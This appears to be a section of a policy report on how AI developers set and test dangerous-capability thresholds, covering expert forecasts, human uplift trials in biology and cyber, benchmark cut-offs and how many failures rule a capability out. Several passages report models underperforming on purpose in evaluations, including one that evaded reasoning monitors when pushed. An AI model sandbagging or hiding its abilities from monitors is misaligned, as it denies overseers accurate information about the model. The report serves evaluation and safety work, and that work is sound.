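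### Are recorded guesses better than unrecorded ones?

One fair objection is that nine people are too few to represent a field. Larger panels are possible, but they usually answer broader questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk. In the recruitment channels where responses could be tracked, 20% of those invited completed the study, almost the same share as accepted in the ransomware study. Recruiting more widely would not solve the shortage, because few experts on AI policy could say how often ransomware gangs fail at a particular step. The people who accept may also differ from those who decline, for instance by being more worried about AI.

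Secrecy is harder to overcome. People who know about state weapons programmes may not be free to join a panel. Biologists may have to keep their reasoning private, in which case outsiders can't check the resulting number.

Averaging estimates across a larger panel reduces individual errors but doesn't correct errors that most members share, as when nearly everyone expects a capability after 2030 and it arrives in 2025. The organisers can also introduce shared errors, because they choose the threat model, the benchmark and the baseline. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts who review a finished baseline may stay too close to its figures.

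The main reply, as with thresholds described in words, is that a company without a procedure relies on the same kinds of judgement without recording them. Anterola and colleagues say that companies have set their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". By contrast, the respondents in the virology study gave dates, so outsiders could discover that their forecasts were wrong by years.

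This is a good argument for recording judgements, but it doesn't make the resulting numbers accurate enough to set a threshold on their own. A developer could instead check whether its decision depends on which experts it believes. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasts for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. At least three quarters of the forecasts were therefore below a risk limit of 2%, but they fell on both sides of a 0.1% limit. With the 0.1% limit, the developer should choose a stricter capability threshold or look for evidence that could settle the disagreement.

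New evidence can bring a panel closer together. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the 77 respondents again after telling them the result of the laboratory trial. The median forecast of the outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The range of forecasts narrowed noticeably. But the respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything new about the risk.

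## What can human uplift studies show about where a threshold lies?

The laboratory trial that led some of Parry and colleagues' forecasters to lower their estimates was a human uplift study. In such a study, researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in a threat model and let a randomly chosen half of them use the AI system. Both groups attempt the same proxy tasks, and assessors judge the results without knowing who had access to the system. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if one does much better, the system is the likely reason.

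Researchers can state uplift as a ratio or as a difference. If 10% of people succeed without the system and 20% succeed with it, the ratio is two and the difference is ten percentage points.

### When does a threshold call for a trial?

A developer needs a human uplift study, or a good substitute, if its threshold concerns how much a system helps people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of five company frameworks and a US government guide. Amazon's framework refers to "material" uplift for people who are not subject-matter experts, and Anthropic's refers to whether a system can "significantly" help people with basic training. Testing a threshold for what a model can do by itself, such as finding unknown software flaws, doesn't require human participants.

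The words "material" and "significantly" don't specify how much uplift is too much, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that such subjective wording is common. Companies also use "uplift" in different senses. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next, not for improvement in what people can do.

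"Significant" also has a statistical meaning. A difference is statistically significant if it would rarely arise by chance when the system has no effect, usually less than 5% of the time. Significance depends partly on the number of participants, so a trivial improvement can be significant in a trial with thousands of people, while a dangerous one may not be in a trial with ten. A significance test therefore can't replace a decision about how much uplift is acceptable.

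### Plans on paper and the first numerical cut-off

The early controlled trials assessed written work. In 2024, the research organisation RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. It found no significant difference in the plans' viability, but the models dated from the summer of 2023. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. It found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

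Anthropic found more uplift in a 2025 trial with eight to ten people in each group. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, and participants who used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) says that uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

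Anthropic also set a threshold in advance, a ratio of two, for a separate series of expert trials that scored written protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that the ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for its successor, Opus 4.5.

A small trial that finds a ratio of 1.97 can't show whether the true ratio is below two. In an invented example, nine people with the model average 59.1 points and nine without it average 30, a ratio of 1.97. If one person in the first group had scored eight or nine points more, the ratio would have reached two. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues warn that this may not be a real drop in capability, because a model that recognises an uplift trial may underperform in it.

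A developer who uses a ratio also has to explain what it means for harm. Doubling a success rate of one in ten adds far more risk than doubling a rate of one in a million, so the same ratio can be alarming or negligible depending on the baseline.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Written plans leave out the manual skill that laboratory work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial that includes it. The participants were 153 adults recruited around Boston, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet without AI (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without safety classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests), which suits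 an inability argument.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials, told participants what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. They registered their main question beforehand, which was how many participants would complete a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

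Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The main result therefore depends on nine completions, and one more in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

The AI group did somewhat better at individual steps. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had more people succeed on 21 of the steps. But the models often gave wrong answers about the DNA task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

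Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. Using a Bayesian model, they estimated that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it, with a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62.

### Which thresholds can the result exclude?

A developer can exclude a threshold only if it lies above the whole range. The table applies this rule to five possible thresholds. The range in the last row is calculated from the four successes among 77 people.

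| Possible threshold | Range from the trial | Can the developer exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes success at a typical task 5 times as likely | 0.74 to 2.62 | Yes |
| 3 times as likely | 0.74 to 2.62 | Yes |
| 2 times as likely | 0.74 to 2.62 | No |
| 1.5 times as likely | 0.74 to 2.62 | No |
| With AI, half of novices complete the core sequence | 2% to 13% of novices | Yes |

The results apply only to these models, tasks and participants. Even so, a developer with a cut-off of two, like Anthropic's, could not use this trial to show that its model was below the cut-off. It couldn't show that the model was above it either, because the trial's range includes no effect and even a small negative one.

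The trial lacked the power to detect a doubling because the tasks were much harder than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Only five in the internet group did, so the AI group would have needed 13 successes, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, for the difference to be significant under the trial's own test. They calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

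The last row is more encouraging for a developer. Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked experts to assume that AI let half of non-experts make a virus, and the laboratory result is far below half, even at the top of its range. A small trial can therefore provide evidence about whether a threshold stated as a share of people who succeed has been crossed, even if it can't settle the question for a threshold stated as a ratio.

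The ratio of 1.42 also applies to one task at a time. If it held independently at three consecutive steps, the combined uplift would be about 2.9. The researchers' model estimates only 1.32 for the whole core sequence, so their data show no sign of this compounding, but a developer whose threat model has many more steps would still have to consider it.

### Similar models can pass one trial and fail another

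Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices given AI had many of the same models as participants in Hong and colleagues' study, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. They were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, they also outperformed experts who had only the internet.

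The whole interval lies above two, so the models exceed a twofold cut-off in this trial, while the laboratory trial is inconclusive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies range from written tests to laboratory work. It recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning experiments, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. A threshold should specify the task as well as the amount of uplift, because otherwise the developer can choose whichever kind of trial gives the more convenient result.

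The larger result also has weaknesses. Ten people answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and a few found the questions from two of the sets online. But models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. The novices were not getting the most out of the models, so a more practised user might gain more than the trial measured.

### The Threshold Exceedance Framework

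In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, mostly from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, published a framework that turns phrases like "material uplift" into criteria for a trial. It covers who takes part, which attacks they plan and how assessors decide whether the model helped too much.

| Criterion | How the researchers applied it |
|---|---|
| Participants are not experts | For most types of weapon, at least one relevant university course but no completed degree in the subject |
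| The threat is broad and severe enough | Plans cover the main stages of an attack, which is meant to cause at least 100 casualties |
| Material uplift | The model makes plans better than public tools do, by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the rating scale |
| Expert-level instruction | At least 10% of ratings put the model's instruction at expert level or above |
| Interactive instruction | The model gives scientific or technical instructions in more than 70% of cases |
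| Reliability | Experts think the plans are more likely to work than past plots were |

The model exceeds the threshold only if it meets all four capability criteria. To show material uplift, it must improve at least one measure of plan quality both when people use the model from the start and when they use it to revise an existing plan. Gupta and colleagues test the two uses separately because a model may be good at one but not the other.

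They applied the framework to an unreleased model in a study of 527 participants, who were divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group wrote plans without the model and revised them with it the next day, a second never used the model, and a third used it from the start. Each plan received four to six ratings from experts who didn't know which plans involved the model.

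The model's instruction met the expert-level criterion for all four types of weapon, but only the radiological plans met the criteria for material uplift and reliability. Uplift was least concerning for the biological plans. Amazon then added training against the dangerous uses and updated its content filter, and the model fell below the thresholds in a second test. Since the second result depends on safeguards, it doesn't support an inability argument.

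These criteria are clearly better than the word "material" alone, because an outsider can dispute each one, and several should be disputed. The rule about 10% of the scale measures a difference, so a rise in a plan's estimated chance of success from 1% to 10% would fall just short, even though success had become ten times as likely. A ratio can make a tiny change look large, since a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% counts as a doubling. The difference matters more for harm, but the acceptable difference should depend on how many people would attempt the attack and how many they would kill, and the 10% rule accounts for neither.

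The reliability criterion gives odd results because its threshold for each type of weapon is the past success rate. Would-be attackers used an agent in about 55% of recorded chemical plots but only 7% of radiological ones. The radiological plans passed with an average rating of 23%, which would have fallen far short of the chemical threshold. An AI model therefore reaches the threshold most easily for the weapons that attackers have rarely managed to use. The 7% figure also comes from just three of 42 plots.

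It is also unclear how the radiological plans met the rule for material uplift. Gupta and colleagues' written account describes a significant improvement in plans made with the model from the start, but doesn't identify a measure that also improved in revised plans, as their rule requires. A model that fails any one capability criterion is below the threshold, which makes false alarms less likely but also makes it easier for a developer to claim inability.

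### A cyber trial that went out of date

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at RAND for the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three simulated attacks, and half of the participants used AI models from 2025. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

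On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Novices' gains were largest on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped them get started, through basic skills, motivation or both, more than it helped with each later step.

The trial was a weak test of inability even for its own time, because the models kept some of their safeguards. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. An attacker with an unrestricted model wouldn't have lost time to refusals.

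RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs, had solved every challenge from the trial. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it took less than an hour per challenge and cost under $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had eight hours. The prompts to Claude Code contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck.

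The newer test had no human comparison group, but it hardly needed one, because a person who can install the tool can now complete attacks that almost nobody in the trial could. The models had improved since the trial, and they carried out the attack themselves instead of advising a person in a chat window. Since the newer test used models that were publicly available as of April, the trial's null result was already out of date when RAND published it. But as Sperisen and colleagues point out, the challenges had no active defenders, so they don't show how the same agents would do against a well-defended company.

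Progress in biology is harder to see, partly because nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with a 2026 model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a small planning trial of Beam, a 2026 open-weight model, in which the comparison group used another AI model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and participants did no laboratory work. Beam also scored 48.5% on a written test of molecular biology, where 33% is already above the median for expert biologists. But Reflection AI cautions that this score doesn't show whether the model would improve a person's experiments.

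### How closely do volunteers resemble attackers?

An error in a trial matters for an inability argument mainly if it hides uplift, as weak motivation can. Attackers may care enough to persist for years, but most of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. The researchers thought this reduced the temptation to cheat, but it also gave them less reason to try hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, warns that incentives may change performance dramatically.

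Short trials may have a similar effect. Hong and colleagues offered participants 156 hours of laboratory time over eight weeks, which is long for a trial but short for a weapons project, and prohibited them from studying at home. Someone with another six months might have finished the core sequence, and a model that speeds up the early steps could then have made more difference to the final result.

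Participants may also use the system badly. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. More practice might not have helped, though, since participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

Another source of error is AI use in the control group. Search engines now include AI answers, and participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools in the laboratory, but four people in the internet group still admitted to occasional use. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. A trial that restricted AI use less strictly could easily find no difference between the groups because both had used AI.

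Steps that a study leaves out can bias its result in either direction. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and let participants do the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and combine the steps, which makes overall success less likely. The trial can't show whether AI would help more or less with those additional steps.

The choice of participants also limits what a study can show. Gupta and colleagues exclude skilled people because they could already plan an attack without the model. That is reasonable for a threshold about novices. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and that even a modest improvement in a state's capabilities could matter. A trial with students can't support a claim about such groups or states. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns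 models that replace scarce specialists, and recruiting enough suitable people for a trial of that would be practically impossible.

### An anchor for the threshold, but weak evidence of inability

The main reason to rely on these trials is that they apply the idea of marginal risk directly, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues. They show what people can do with a model, which a benchmark of the model's own abilities does not show. Trials have also corrected estimates made by other methods. For example, the laboratory result was far below what forecasters had predicted.

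After a small laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes the way people work, arguing that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions could help a developer find the steps where a model helps most. But a developer making an inability argument does need a yes-or-no answer, which a description of how ten people worked can't provide.

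Each view is right about a different use of a trial. To set a threshold, a developer needs to know how test scores relate to what people can achieve, and even an imprecise trial helps with that. For example, the laboratory result suggests that a threshold set at expert level on a written virology test may be too strict for a threat model about novices. To show that a new model is safe, the developer needs the whole range of plausible uplift to lie below the threshold. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish this, and it is easier to get with fewer participants.

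The usual standards of good science don't fix the problem, because they mostly guard against claiming an effect that isn't there. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, ten times stricter than usual. That is sensible for a researcher claiming that AI helps people, but in a safety case it would let a larger number of dangerous models pass if the developer treated every non-significant result as reassuring. The paper also recommends reporting the effect size with a confidence interval, which a safety case needs.

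A developer could therefore first choose how much uplift is unacceptable, then calculate how many participants a trial would need to exclude it. By a rough calculation, the laboratory trial would need about 230 people per group to exclude a doubling if exactly 6.6% of each group succeeded. It would need about 620 per group, eight times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a 90% chance of excluding a doubling when the model has no effect. Few developers could run a trial that large for every model, so they will mostly have to use occasional trials to calibrate cheaper tests, and leave a wider safety margin where the trials are imprecise.

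## What test result is enough to rule a capability out?

Instead of running a human trial, a developer can use a cheaper test made up of proxy tasks and treat the model as harmless if it scores low enough. The developer sets the cut-off by measuring how people of known skill score on the same tasks.

### From a threshold in words to a cut-off

In their cyber template, Goemans and colleagues want cut-offs that match the skill of different types of attacker. Ideally, evaluators would have non-experts and apprentices attempt the tasks with only internet search. For example, if non-experts solved 10% of the tasks and apprentices solved 40%, the cut-off would be 40%, and a model would pass if non-experts using it scored below that. If nobody can run the experiment, experts can estimate how each type of attacker would score.

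Gekker and colleagues add three requirements for a usable threshold. It should be reasonably easy to measure, there should be reason to think that a model above it makes the attack more likely, and experts reviewing the results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. They want developers to settle the definition before testing, because a dispute at the design stage does much less damage than one at the final assessment.

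OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company applied this approach to Astra, its most capable broadly released model as of September 2026. OpenAI's "High" biological threshold concerns help for novices. The company supposes that a main bottleneck for novices is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how that people seldom write down). It therefore uses four written tests of that skill.

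| Test | People behind the baseline | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 virologists | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 12 experts with PhDs | 36% | 48% | 63% |

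For three of the tests, the cut-off is the 80th percentile, the score that about one in five experts exceeded. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. OpenAI gives no reason for choosing the 80th percentile instead of the average. The choice makes no difference on the virology test, because Astra scored far above both the 80th percentile and the expert average of 22%. On the published protocols, Astra is below the 80th percentile but could still be better than a typical expert. Small groups also make the cut-offs imprecise, since with 12 experts, two or three people determine the 80th percentile.

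The last column is necessary because Astra refuses some questions. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on what the model could have scored. For tacit knowledge, this raises the score from below the cut-off to above it. Counting refusals as correct is cautious, but a score that consists largely of refusals is weak evidence of what the model knows. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. A third method is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training to refuse, as OpenAI did in several of its tests for the higher "Critical" level. This suits an inability argument best, because the argument concerns what the model could do with no safeguards.

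### How the choice of tasks can mislead

Goemans and colleagues name two weaknesses in this approach. Evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on, especially if a high score would delay a launch. And because skills interact, adding up scores on separate tasks may not capture everything a model can do in a real attack. They propose that outsiders check the tasks and cut-offs, or that developers follow a shared task standard.

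The choice of tests can bias a result even when it is made in good faith. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded the High cut-off, because scores may have reached their ceiling. This is a good reason, because a test that every new model passes can't tell models apart. But only two of the present tests would remain, and Astra exceeds the cut-off on only one of them. A reviewer could reasonably ask OpenAI to keep reporting the old results until it has replacement tests.

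Capture-the-flag tests, which the cyber template uses as its example, can likewise rule out much less than they could in 2024. Anterola and colleagues reject the benchmark Cybench because leading models already solve about 93% of it, and OpenAI has retired the capture-the-flag tests it once used for the High cyber level.

Scoring rules can also make a model look safer than it is. In one task from ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in V8 (Google's engine for running JavaScript), Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different known flaw and used that to run its own code. In ExploitGym, another set of tasks, a break-in counts only if the model used the intended flaw, and partial progress earns nothing. This is a sensible way to measure one skill, but it leaves out break-ins through other flaws, which an attacker would also use.

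Difficulty labels are another weak point. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware, with tasks grouped by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models solved a larger share of the hard tasks than of the medium ones, so a developer who set the cut-off at "solves hard tasks" would be relying on difficulty predictions that the results don't support.

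### How many failures rule a success rate out?

Even with good tasks, a developer has to allow for the model failing by chance. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can exclude a success rate of p with 95% confidence if this chance is 5% or less. After ten failures in a row, the developer can therefore exclude success rates above about 26%, since (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

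| Success rate to exclude | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Ruling out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence takes 59 failures in a row. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a probability of about 0.051 of failing 58 times in a row, and about 0.048 of failing 59 times. If the model succeeds once, the developer needs 93 attempts in total, with no other success, to reach the same conclusion.

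Whether a 5% success rate is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64%. ExploitBench allows for repeated attempts by giving full credit if any of five succeeds completely. A cut-off should state the number of attempts it assumes, because a model that does poorly on its first attempt can do well on its best of five.

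A developer who repeats one exercise also learns only about that exercise. All 59 failures could come from a single obstacle, as may have happened when Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network of a simulated industrial site. A broader claim requires several different exercises, with enough attempts at each.

A safety case treats a system as unsafe until someone shows otherwise, so the developer should assume that the model has the dangerous capability unless there are enough failures to refute this, and ten failures are usually too few.

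### A trigger at the first full completion

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared cyber trigger for all companies, based on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. Evaluators would fix the test set-up in advance, including the number of runs and a budget of 100 million tokens per run (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes).

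They prefer zero to a cut-off such as 5% because no model from before 2026 had completed the attack, and because any particular percentage would be easier to dispute. They intend zero as the lowest of several triggers. Higher ones would cover finding software flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full completions | True completion rates compatible with the result |
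|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (10 million tokens) | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 26% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

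The last column gives one-sided 95% limits for models with no completions and exact two-sided 95% intervals for the other two. Anterola and colleagues instead list the success rate of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%, but 10 or 15 failures are too few to establish that. There are also too few runs to rank the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. If they were equally able, a gap as large as two completions against six would still appear about one time in six.

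The rule needs to specify a token budget because models get further with more tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A fixed budget makes companies' results comparable, but a well-funded attacker could use more tokens than the evaluators did.

Anterola and colleagues require the exact lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero, to keep the decision from depending on "a single noisy draw". This bound is roughly the lowest true rate compatible with the result. Any single completion puts it above zero. One completion in ten runs gives a one-sided 95% bound of about 0.5%, and one in a thousand gives a smaller bound that is still positive. The rule therefore doesn't protect against one lucky run. To do so, it would have to require the bound to exceed some positive rate. With a limit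 of 5%, a model would need three completions in ten runs, and GPT-5.5 would fall short.

For an inability argument, missing a capable model is a more serious error than flagging an incapable one. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs. The number of runs also sets an unstated threshold on the success rate. A model has an even chance of setting off the trigger if its true rate is about 7% with ten runs, or about 1% with 59. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to register the number of runs beforehand but don't propose one, so a developer who hoped to stay below the trigger could register a small number.

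Acting on one completion is still defensible, because a single successful run proves that the model can complete the attack, provided evaluators have checked that it took no shortcut and that the grading was correct. The rule would be clearer if it were worded as "any verified completion" and specified a minimum number of runs.

### How much margin should a developer leave?

A safety margin has to cover weak capability elicitation, deliberate underperformance by the model and improvements that people make after release. Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation effort may be enough for threat models with unsophisticated attackers. For the most capable attackers, they want evaluators to use the best known methods, including tools and fine-tuning, and to keep refining them until further effort brings little gain. A state might still elicit more, for example by fine-tuning the model on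 a private collection of software flaws. They recommend "sufficiently conservative" thresholds to cover this, but don't say how conservative.

The results from "The Last Ones" allow a rough estimate of the error from testing with a limited token budget. Suppose a developer tests with 10 million tokens per run but is worried about models that would average 22 steps with 100 million. If the larger budget can improve performance by 59%, the developer should act when a model averages about 14 steps in testing, since 14 × 1.59 is about 22. This margin accounts only for the token budget, and better tools or fine-tuning would require a wider one.

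A margin also requires tests that show when a model comes close to the threshold, so Gekker and colleagues recommend measuring performance somewhat below the threshold as well as at it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of the 32 steps on average but never finished the attack, and newer models finished it two months later. Counting only full completions would have given Opus 4.6 the same score of zero as GPT-4o, which completed fewer than two steps.

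Deliberate underperformance is harder to allow for, because a model that can hide its ability might produce almost any low score. Goemans and colleagues rely on fine-tuning to address this, since training a model on correct solutions should reveal a hidden skill unless the examples are poor or the model fails to generalise from them. In 2024 they considered such deception very unlikely in the models of the time. OpenAI has since found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could underperform in evaluations undetected by monitors that read its written reasoning. A clean monitoring record therefore can't rule out that Astra does this on its own initiative, though the finding doesn't show that it does.

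Evaluators can at least investigate scores that are surprisingly low. On a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, Astra scored 0%, although the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. There may be an innocent explanation, as OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some interim versions of the model found a clue in the test's settings to how many answers were correct.

The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues has two buffers for later improvements. One covers a year of expected gains from prompting and surrounding software. The other covers further training, described as using "over 10%" of the computing power of the original training. That figure has no upper limit, which a buffer that can run out needs. The developer would support both buffers with forecasts of how much such changes raise performance. If analysts expected a gain of ten points within the year, for instance,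 the score that triggers action should be at least ten points below the dangerous one.

### When developers could not rule a threshold out

In several decisions since 2025, developers have treated a model as dangerous without showing that it was. Anthropic did so in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that the model had not been shown to have passed the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that it had. Anthropic's evidence included a small planning trial.

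Preparation made this decision easier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began work on the protections before any model required them, because it expected new models to be increasingly likely to reach the threshold. When the test result was inconclusive, the company could therefore apply safeguards that were nearly ready, and anyone who wanted to release the model without them had the burden of proof.

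OpenAI followed the same principle in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a terminal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the company would treat the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the product appeared riskier than earlier models on certain safety tests. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

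OpenAI repeated the precaution for GPT-5 and still describes Astra's High rating in biology as precautionary, though it says laboratory uplift studies might eventually change its conclusion. In effect, the company now needs much less evidence to put a model in the High category than to take one out.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

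The new evidence came from harder and less familiar targets. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a version from 20 flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts also had it attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and they supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. When the experts noticed that this version lacked some protections, Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

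A strict reader could call this incomplete, because the threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems and flaws of every severity. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of the hardest tasks. The two teams may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". If experts can disagree about that word, the threshold doesn't meet Gekker and colleagues' requirement that it be easy to resolve. Given this doubt, OpenAI took the cautious view, which was reasonable because seven failures rule out only success rates above about 35%.

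### Less caution at the higher biological thresholds

Developers have been more willing to accept low scores as evidence that a model had not crossed a second, higher threshold. OpenAI concluded that Astra need not be treated as Critical in biology because it stayed below the cut-offs in four tests. It came closest in a test of predicting which variants of a viral shell will assemble properly, where it scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. The other three results were much further from their cut-offs.

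OpenAI calls the cut-offs preliminary. It set three of them with the help of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says choosing them was difficult. It warns that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, but doesn't say whether the cut-offs include a margin for this. All four tests concern biological design, but a model can also reach the Critical level by engineering a biological threat from start to finish without human help, which these tests don't measure directly.

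Anthropic made a comparable judgement in June 2026, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic accepts that the model helps, so the likely disagreement is over how much help is too much. A month earlier, the company had reworded that threshold so that significant help alone no longer meets it. Mythos 5 might not have crossed the old version either, because the old version required greater damage, but that would have been harder to argue.

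Ruling out a capability should require stronger evidence at a higher threshold, because the potential harm is greater. In these two cases, it seems to have required weaker evidence. OpenAI required evidence before it would treat a model as safe at the lower biological threshold, but accepted scores below provisional cut-offs at the higher one. A likely reason is that safeguards are more disruptive at the higher threshold. The companies had suitable safeguards ready, or nearly ready, by the time they had to decide about the lower threshold. A model at OpenAI's Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI had to pause work on Astra to put cyber safeguards in place.

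### What remains once a model has crossed one threshold

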